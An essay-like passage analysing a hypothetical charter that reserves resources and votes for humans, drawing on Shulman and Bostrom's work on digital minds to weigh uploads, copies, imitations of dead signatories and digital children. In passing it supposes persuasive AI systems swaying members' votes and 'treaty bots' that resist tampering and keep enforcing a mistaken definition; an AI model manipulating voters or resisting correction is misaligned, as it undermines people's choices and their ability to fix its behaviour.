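The state laws only keep AI systems out of a category, while the sample charter also sets aside resources and votes for the people inside it. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) made a similar proposal in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, arguing that humans could keep a tiny part of the world's resources and still do extremely well. They wrote mostly about AI systems that were never human, but they also want people to be free to become something other than human, which makes it hard to say who should own the reserved resources.

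### Three ways to divide everything

The proposal starts from the possibility of "super-beneficiaries", beings that turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than humans do. Digital minds might need few resources, think thousands of times faster than people and enjoy things without getting bored. In one of Shulman and Bostrom's examples, the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 months of life instead of one. In a shortage, there would be a powerful argument for giving the energy to the digital minds. A simple utilitarian would have humans give up all their resources once they were no longer useful, even if humanity died out as a result.

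Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies:

- A: humans get all resources.
- B: super-beneficiaries get all resources.
- C: super-beneficiaries get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%.

Someone who cares only about total well-being should rate C about 99.99% as good as B. Shulman and Bostrom think C may be more than 90% as good as A from an ordinary human point of view, because digital minds would make the world so much richer. Each side gives up little under C, so both have reason to settle on it in advance rather than gamble on getting everything.

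Bostrom and Shulman later suggested some minimum levels for humans, starting with the one they thought easiest to defend. Everyone should have access to a "fantastically good life", including the option of "posthuman" development, and at least one quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe. "Incumbent humanity" should also control a significant fraction of all resources, for example 10%, spread widely. A quadrillionth each for 8 billion people adds up to 0.0008% of the total. Policy C would give each person 12.5 quadrillionths, and a 10% reserve, the same size as the charter's, would give each person 12,500 quadrillionths.

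Mathers, in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, complains that Shulman and Bostrom never explain where the 90% comes from. Presumably they assume that extra resources help a person less and less, but the figure depends heavily on how quickly the benefit shrinks. If each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of well-being, moving from A to C takes away four of those increases. C is then 90% as good as A only if A provides 40 of them, or 10⁴⁰ times the resources at which life is barely worth living, which may be more than the universe contains. If well-being instead approaches a ceiling, following the curve *r* / (*r* + *h*), where *r* is a person's resources and *h* is the amount that gets her halfway to the ceiling, then A needs to provide only about 90,000 times *h*. That would be easily achievable in a very rich future.

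An upload may not have such a ceiling. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a digital mind can buy faster hardware, and that at low speeds, doubling the spending nearly doubles the amount of life the mind experiences. They acknowledge that enhanced and uploaded humans could share some of the advantages of digital minds. The claim that humans lose little under C is therefore strongest for people who keep their present bodies and brains.

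### An invitation to leave the protected group

The proposal reserves resources and votes for humans, but it also promises them posthuman options, which encourage them to become something other than human. Bostrom and Shulman hold that emulation can count as survival, much like waking from a coma. On their view, an uploaded signatory is still the same person and presumably still belongs to "incumbent humanity". They never define that phrase, however, and a court that read "humanity" biologically would exclude her.

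Suppose the charter used the biological reading and 99% of the signatories uploaded. The 80 million who stayed behind would own a reserve meant for 8 billion, so each would have 100 times the original share. They would profit from every departure and might even pay for other people to upload. Anyone who wanted to upload would have to give up her share first, so the plan would in effect penalize people for using an option it guaranteed.

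If uploads stay in the group, some of the reserve's owners will be fast, copyable and cheap to run, like the minds the reserve was supposed to protect humans from. An upload's human origin gives her a claim to a share, but it doesn't make her safe to live beside. In *3. Uploading*, Roger Dearnaley, who writes about AI alignment on the forum LessWrong, treats this danger as serious because uploads would have ordinary human desires, including the desire for power, and digital advantages that ordinary humans can't match. Dearnaley would forbid most of these advantages or attach conditions to them, such as supervision by a trustworthy AI system.

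### Two principles against discrimination

Shulman and Bostrom suggest testing any arrangement against two principles that Bostrom published earlier with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Both concern moral status, which a being has if it or its interests matter to some degree for the being's own sake. Under the Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination, two beings have the same moral status if they have the same functionality and the same conscious experience, and differ only in what they are made of. Under the Principle of Ontogeny Non-Discrimination, the same is true of beings that differ only in how they came into existence.

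If Ruth's emulation is faithful, the substrate principle forbids giving it a lower moral status because it runs on silicon, and the ontogeny principle forbids giving it a lower status because technicians started it in a clinic. Neither principle depends on whether the upload is Ruth, so even a philosopher who thinks Ruth died in the scanner would have to give the upload and the second copy the moral status of a human being.

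Shulman and Bostrom leave room for treating many AI systems differently from humans. Some digital minds would differ from one another more than a human mind differs from a cat's, so people might owe them different things. But Shulman and Bostrom concede that this argument does not apply to whole brain emulations. An emulation reproduces a human mind, so it has the needs, fears and abilities that shape how people treat one another. The charter's clause on digital minds groups Ruth's upload with systems that may share only her hardware.

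Mathers objects that the substrate principle has a misleading name, because it applies only where both beings are conscious. Someone who believes that only biological neurons can produce consciousness can accept the principle and still deny that any upload has interests. Mathers is right, so the principle cannot settle Ruth's case by itself. Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026) explain in *New Paper in Draft* that the dispute between biological and functionalist theories of consciousness is still open. *Why digital minds could be a big deal* argues for functionalism on the grounds that human experiences vary systematically with what the brain's processes do, yet stay fairly stable through much variation in cells and brain chemistry. The post presents this as evidence rather than proof, and puts the chance that AI systems could matter morally at about 70%.

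Equal moral status also doesn't require equal treatment. Bostrom and Shulman mention several reasons for unequal treatment, including promises, family ties and the ease of copying software. To test whether a rule is fair, they suggest asking whether people would accept it for humans in the same position. If humans could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor, governments would surely limit births or make parents pay a deposit. If rich people could duplicate themselves before an election, constitutions would change so that clones could not decide the result. A limit on the votes of copies passes this test, because it applies to anyone who can copy herself. The charter's exclusion of digital minds fails it, because it would take away Ruth's vote even if she never copied herself.

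### Other reasons to favour humans

States generally spend more on poor citizens than on poorer foreigners, so humans might claim a similar right to put their own group first. Shulman and Bostrom warn that people once used arguments of this kind to justify oppressing other humans, and that this one might resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. In a more respectable version, community ties mean that people owe more to those who share their lives than to remote strangers. But Shulman and Bostrom note that this would also favour an AI system that had worked for years as someone's assistant over a human on the other side of the world.

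Community ties are a reason for personal loyalty but a poor basis for owning a tenth of everything. They give Ruth's upload a good claim at first, because she has a widower, old friends and perhaps a job. But a second copy that the clinic starts in a distant data centre has the same memories and may never meet any of these people. The two uploads would then have different claims, even though they are equally good continuations of Ruth. A human hermit would also have a weaker claim than a popular upload or a well-liked chatbot.

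Shulman and Bostrom rely more on compromise under moral uncertainty. Someone may think it likely that all resources should go to super-beneficiaries, and still set some aside for existing humans in case that is wrong. The same caution favours giving Ruth's upload one share. If the upload is Ruth and the other signatories exclude her, an existing human loses what the reserve was meant to protect. If she is somebody new, the others have given one share to someone who probably needs it. But this reasoning doesn't extend to a full share for each of 1,000 copies, since a mistake would then give away about 1,000 times as much.

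Shulman and Bostrom also compare humans to minorities that societies protect at some expense, such as the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British Royal Family. The comparison fits people with biological bodies, who need food, housing and medicine. An upload who is cheap to run can't claim a share of resources on the basis of expensive needs and has to rely on having been promised one.

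Shulman and Bostrom fear that if digital minds multiplied and received the same basic income as humans, the payment would have to fall below what a human needs to live. Mathers replies that many countries pay disabled people benefits that others do not get, and few people call this unfair discrimination. A government could likewise pay humans more because their bodies cost more to maintain. This suggests that the charter could give living humans extra support according to need, while the reserve would still belong to everyone to whom the signatories had promised it.

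### Eighty billion copies

Suppose 1% of the charter's 8 billion signatories, or 80 million people, upload destructively, and each becomes 1,000 running copies. There are then 80 billion copies and 7.92 billion other signatories, for a total of 87.92 billion people if the charter counts every copy as a human being. Under a lineage rule, each original person has one share and one vote, divided among all later versions of that person.

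| | Counting heads | Lineage rule |
|---|---|---|
| Votes held by all copies together | 91% | 1% |
| Votes held by everyone else | 9% | 99% |
| Share of someone who never uploaded, compared with the original share | 9% | 100% |
| Share of a single copy, compared with the original share | 9% | 0.1% |
| Total held by one uploaded person's 1,000 copies | 91 original shares | 1 original share |

If a fraction *u* of the signatories upload and each becomes *n* copies, one vote per head gives the copies *un* / (*un* + 1 − *u*) of the votes. If 1% upload, they have half the votes at 99 copies each and a majority at 100. Requiring two thirds of the vote for an amendment would help very little, because 199 copies each would be enough to pass one. Under the lineage rule, the number of copies doesn't affect anyone else.

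This calculation doesn't assume that uploads are super-beneficiaries. Mathers accuses Shulman and Bostrom of confusing two claims here, since a large population of digital minds may have a strong collective claim even if each member benefits no more than a human does from the same resources. The distinction matters because the lineage rule limits the claims that people can create by copying but does nothing about a single mind that gets a thousand times as much well-being from each dollar.

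Dearnaley proposed the lineage rule under the slogan "One Upload, One Vote". Because each upload once had a body, Dearnaley would count the original biological person and have all the copies share that person's vote and rights. Shulman and Bostrom had already suggested a similar rule for votes as one possible adjustment. In their example, anyone who makes duplicates might have to share her voting power with them.

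### Sharing one vote

The two versions can give different results when copies make copies. Suppose Ruth's upload divides into Ann and Beth, who come to disagree about the charter, and Ann then makes 998 more copies of herself. If the lineage splits its vote equally among all its members, Ann and her copies have 99.9% of it and Beth has 0.1%. If Ann and her copies share only Ann's half, Beth keeps the other half. The second version is better because no copy can outvote another by copying herself.

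Sharing one vote among a person's copies still requires a rule about copies made without consent. Suppose a thief copies Beth a million times without her permission. If she had to share her vote with those copies, she would lose almost all of her voting power, so political opponents could silence someone by pirating her. The extra copies should perhaps get no vote until a court has investigated. Bostrom and Shulman accept that the law might limit the political power of copies made through illegal mass replication, even though they have the same moral status as anyone else.

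Merging raises a further problem. Schwitzgebel (2015), in *how robots and monsters might break*, imagined a being that splits into a million individuals, claims a vote and a welfare payment for each, and then merges back into one very well-off individual. The lineage rule prevents this, because the being has one share throughout. But if two different signatories merge, the combined mind seems to inherit two votes. A rich upload could then, in effect, buy poor uploads' votes by paying them to merge with her. The simplest protection would be to give a merged mind only one of its founders' votes.

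Resources are harder to divide than votes. Suppose one share of the reserve is just enough to support one living human. At the rate in Shulman and Bostrom's energy example, it would support 120 digital minds, so 1,000 copies splitting it would get about an eighth of what they needed. The copies who went without would not have chosen to exist. A deposit like the one Shulman and Bostrom mention for parents would help, since anyone who wanted another copy would first have to set aside enough to run it.

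The LessWrong post *personhood for digital minds is good* supports a "market personhood" similar to that of corporations, without the vote, because nobody yet has the tools to stop one mind from voting many times through its copies. That is a fair reason for caution about AI systems, but an uploaded signatory already had a vote, and the lineage rule stops her copies from casting extra ones. The rule is less useful for AI systems that were never human, because they have no original person to count. Caviola and Saad note that when a single program runs as many parallel instances, it may be unclear what makes something one distinct digital mind.

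### Five ways to define the protected group

The lineage rule is one of at least five ways to define who owns the reserve and votes on amendments. The table shows how each would apply to the charter.

| Definition | Whom it wrongly excludes | Whom it wrongly admits | How people could game it | Children born later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology: living members of our species | Uploaded signatories | A living human body that an AI system controls through an implant | Grow human bodies to order, or encourage others to upload | Included if they have human bodies |
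| A dated list of the people alive at signing | Everyone born afterwards | Anyone who successfully impersonates a listed person | Steal an identity, or hide a death | Excluded, unless they can inherit |
| The lineage rule | Possibly copies who have become separate people but still share one vote | Distant versions with almost nothing in common with the founder | Revive dead founders as imitations, or pass off copies as children | Each starts a new lineage, if the rule provides for it |
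| Mental capacities, such as giving and responding to reasons | Infants and people with advanced dementia | AI systems that were never human | Mass-produce minds that pass the test | Included once they pass |
| Recognition by existing members | Unpopular people, and uploads whose shares others want | Likeable AI companions | Admit supporters before a vote, or manipulate the voters | Included if the members accept them |

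Biology is the easiest of these tests to check today, but it becomes less reliable as people change. Under a biological test, Leo, who has artificial neurons in a living body, keeps his share, while Ruth's upload loses hers even though it may retain just as much of her original mind. A capacity test fits the two non-discrimination principles best because it ignores both material and origin. But any sufficiently capable AI system would also pass, so the reserve would no longer be specifically for humans. A builder could also produce billions of such systems, which would bring back the problem with allocating shares by headcount.

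Recognition is flexible, and communities already decide many questions of membership this way. But existing members would gain by turning uploads away, and they might too easily accept digital minds designed to be lovable. Very persuasive AI systems could also sway the vote.

A dated list identifies the signatories precisely but covers nobody else. At today's birth rate, it would leave out more than a billion children within a decade. Some signatories would also keep holding the reserve for as long as their uploads ran. The lineage rule seems the best of the five for people who signed, because it lets them change without multiplying their claims. It depends on a register that distinguishes real uploads from imitations, and copies from children.

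### An imitation of a dead signatory

Suppose Tom, a signatory, dies in 2060 without having his brain preserved. He leaves thousands of emails, voice recordings and videos, and a company uses them to train an AI model to talk like him. The model's replies include his opinions, his stories and the claim that it is Tom. The company then claims his share of the reserve and registers the model to vote.

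Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues, in *Ethics of 'digital duplicates' or AI simulations of real people*, describe such systems as reproducing "aspects or signs" of a person's psychology, values and way of communicating. This fits what Tom's relatives would notice, but reproducing those signs is far from enough to show that his mind is still running. Like the model trained on a diary, the imitation is a simulation of Tom, not an emulation.

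Dearnaley's version of the lineage rule would still let the company's model qualify. It treats a simulation of someone's behaviour as an upload if it is sufficiently accurate and built from large amounts of data about them, and it considers the technical details unimportant. This makes sense as a way to avoid mistreating something that acts like an unhappy human. But it is a bad rule for deciding who inherits Tom's vote, because the company can train the model to pass whatever behavioural test the court adopts.

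The lineage rule would cap Tom at one vote however many copies of the model the company ran, but there are many dead signatories to imitate. Suppose half of the 8 billion signatories have died by 2090 and companies have trained imitations of a tenth of the dead. Leaving aside people born since the signing, those 400 million imitations would hold about 9% of the votes, which could decide a close vote on an amendment. The companies that trained them would have a good idea of how they would vote.

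An imitation might also begin voting while its owner was alive. *One Person, One Bot* (2025) discusses proposals for "digital twins" to represent individual citizens in some democratic decisions. One research project built its twins from little more than demographics and some pairwise preferences. A twin that Tom had authorised could easily keep voting after his death unless the law ended its authority. His family might want it to continue, especially if it also collected his share.

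A better rule would depend on how the mind was made. The claimant would have to show that technicians had scanned Tom's brain, or replaced it gradually, and that the running program came from that procedure. The register could keep a secure record of each scan. Signatories could also leave sealed answers to questions about things they had never told anyone, which an emulation might remember and an imitation would have to guess. This check is weak by itself because people forget things and secrets leak.

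This treats two minds differently according to their origin, but it doesn't breach the ontogeny principle, because that principle is about moral status and Tom's share came from an agreement with Tom. If the imitation turned out to be conscious, nobody should torture it or delete it without a good reason. But it might still have no claim to the dead man's property, just as an actor who played Tom perfectly would have none.

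Bostrom and Shulman complicate this by suggesting that the dead might count as beneficiaries in their own right. They think one could plausibly benefit a dead person by carrying out her wishes, promoting her values or building a "more or less accurate" replica of her. They would give past generations at least some consideration, such as more than 1% of humanity's allocation. Under the charter, 1% of the reserve would equal the shares of 80 million signatories, a large gain for whoever built the replicas. Human trustees could receive the money to carry out a dead person's wishes, and none of these ways of benefiting the dead gives a replica a vote.

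### Children born later

Children born after the signing are human and so are entitled to part of the reserve. Under a lineage rule, each of them would therefore need to start a new lineage, which is easy to apply to babies with human bodies. If nobody died and 130 million were born each year, ten years of births would reduce each signatory's share to about 86% of its original size, and most people would probably think that fair.

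Digital children are harder to fit into the proposal. Schwitzgebel, in *Strange Intelligence*, points out that a system of individual rights needs persons stable enough to be counted. He imagines two AI persons who create an infant by blending their starting settings with some random variation, and who raise it slowly. Such a child looks like a new individual with a good claim to a lineage. At the other extreme, a parent copies her adult self exactly. In between, parents might choose a ready-made adolescent from a library and adjust its personality, or copy themselves with a few small changes. A person who wanted more votes would change each copy just enough for it to be registered as a child.

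He considers a waiting period before new minds can vote. Eighteen years seems excessive for someone who is mentally adult from the start, so he suggests something like seven, a typical wait for immigrants seeking citizenship. He also considers allowing each AI person to divide only once a year, but the population could still double every year and grow a thousandfold in a decade. If 80 million of the charter's signatories were uploads who each made one "child" a year, and the children did the same, they would outnumber the other 7.92 billion signatories within seven years. A seven-year wait would delay their voting majority only until the fourteenth year.

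Schwitzgebel's other suggestion is to give AI persons reproductive lives like those of humans, with similar burdens and delays. This would fit the charter better than a waiting period alone, because digital families would then grow about as fast as human ones. He admits that it might seem needlessly restrictive to the AI persons. A birth quota that applied equally to every parent would come closer to meeting Shulman and Bostrom's test, since living humans would rarely reach it but would still have to accept it if technology let them reproduce faster. A child made in breach of the quota should still get enough to live on, at the parents' expense, because the child did nothing wrong.

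### Whether the framework is too human

Shares, votes and rights may be too closely fitted to humans to work for digital minds. Davis (2022), in *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”*, finds Bostrom and Shulman's proposals "too conservative, too anthropomorphic". Concepts such as consent and exploitation developed among creatures that evolved to dislike being dominated, whereas an AI system's wants depend on its training. Davis imagines bots that a political campaign trained to argue on social media and that keep arguing after the candidate has lost. Silencing them might hurt them more than it would hurt a human, perhaps as much as being unable to breathe. Davis thinks the real mistake was to create minds that want something nobody else wants, and that calling this a free speech problem misses that mistake.

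In a comment on the post, one of the two replied that the *Propositions* were the outline of an abandoned book. They agreed that analogies with familiar cases probably work poorly in this area, but thought that reasoning from first principles might be at least as likely to go wrong. They hoped that using both would be safer than relying on either alone. This is a reasonable defence of a list of tentative ideas, but it would be a weaker defence of a charter that nobody could amend for a century.

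Davis's objection is weaker for uploads than for AI systems. Ruth's upload dislikes being dominated for the same reasons Ruth did, so "consent" and "exploitation" keep their usual meanings when applied to her. The human framework fails for her in fewer cases, when she copies herself, merges or runs at a different speed. Schwitzgebel asks whether a mind running at a hundredth of human speed should have a hundredth of a vote. Under the lineage rule it would have a whole vote, and nobody could gain votes by running faster.

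Mathers also doubts that some minds can feel more intense pleasure than others, partly because nobody knows how to compare pleasures in different individuals. A commenter answered that one could start with a digital copy of a human brain and make a series of changes, each clearly strengthening its experiences. Mathers replied that the matter was too complicated to settle there, but conceded that a simple way of putting all minds on one scale probably fails. If the commenter is right, an altered upload could be the clearest example of a super-beneficiary, and she would also be one of the humans the reserve is meant for.

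Davis likes policy C and thinks it doesn't even need super-beneficiaries. If an AI system wanted only to make paperclips, giving it 99.99% of everything and humans 0.01% would still suit both sides very well. But nobody knows how to make such a deal and be sure the other side will keep it. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that want to uphold the arrangement. Nobody could redesign existing uploads to want this, though, without changing who they are.

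MacAskill and Moorhouse strengthen the case for trying early in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, leaving institutions little time to learn by trial and error. Agreements to share power may then be feasible only if people work on them beforehand. They also want work on the rights of digital beings to begin now. Their argument supports settling the size of a reserve early more than fixing the definition of who owns it, because no uploads, merged minds or digital children exist yet.

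Bostrom and Shulman also describe "treaty bots", AI systems that both sides would build or inspect and that would enforce an agreement indefinitely. These could provide the outside enforcement that humanity lacks when it tries to bind itself. Bostrom and Shulman acknowledge that the method fails if the less capable side cannot find weaknesses that the other has hidden in the design. The builders would also have to give the system a definition of "human being" before they switched it on. If that definition excluded Ruth and the system resisted tampering well, it would keep denying her a share long after everyone agreed that the definition was a mistake.
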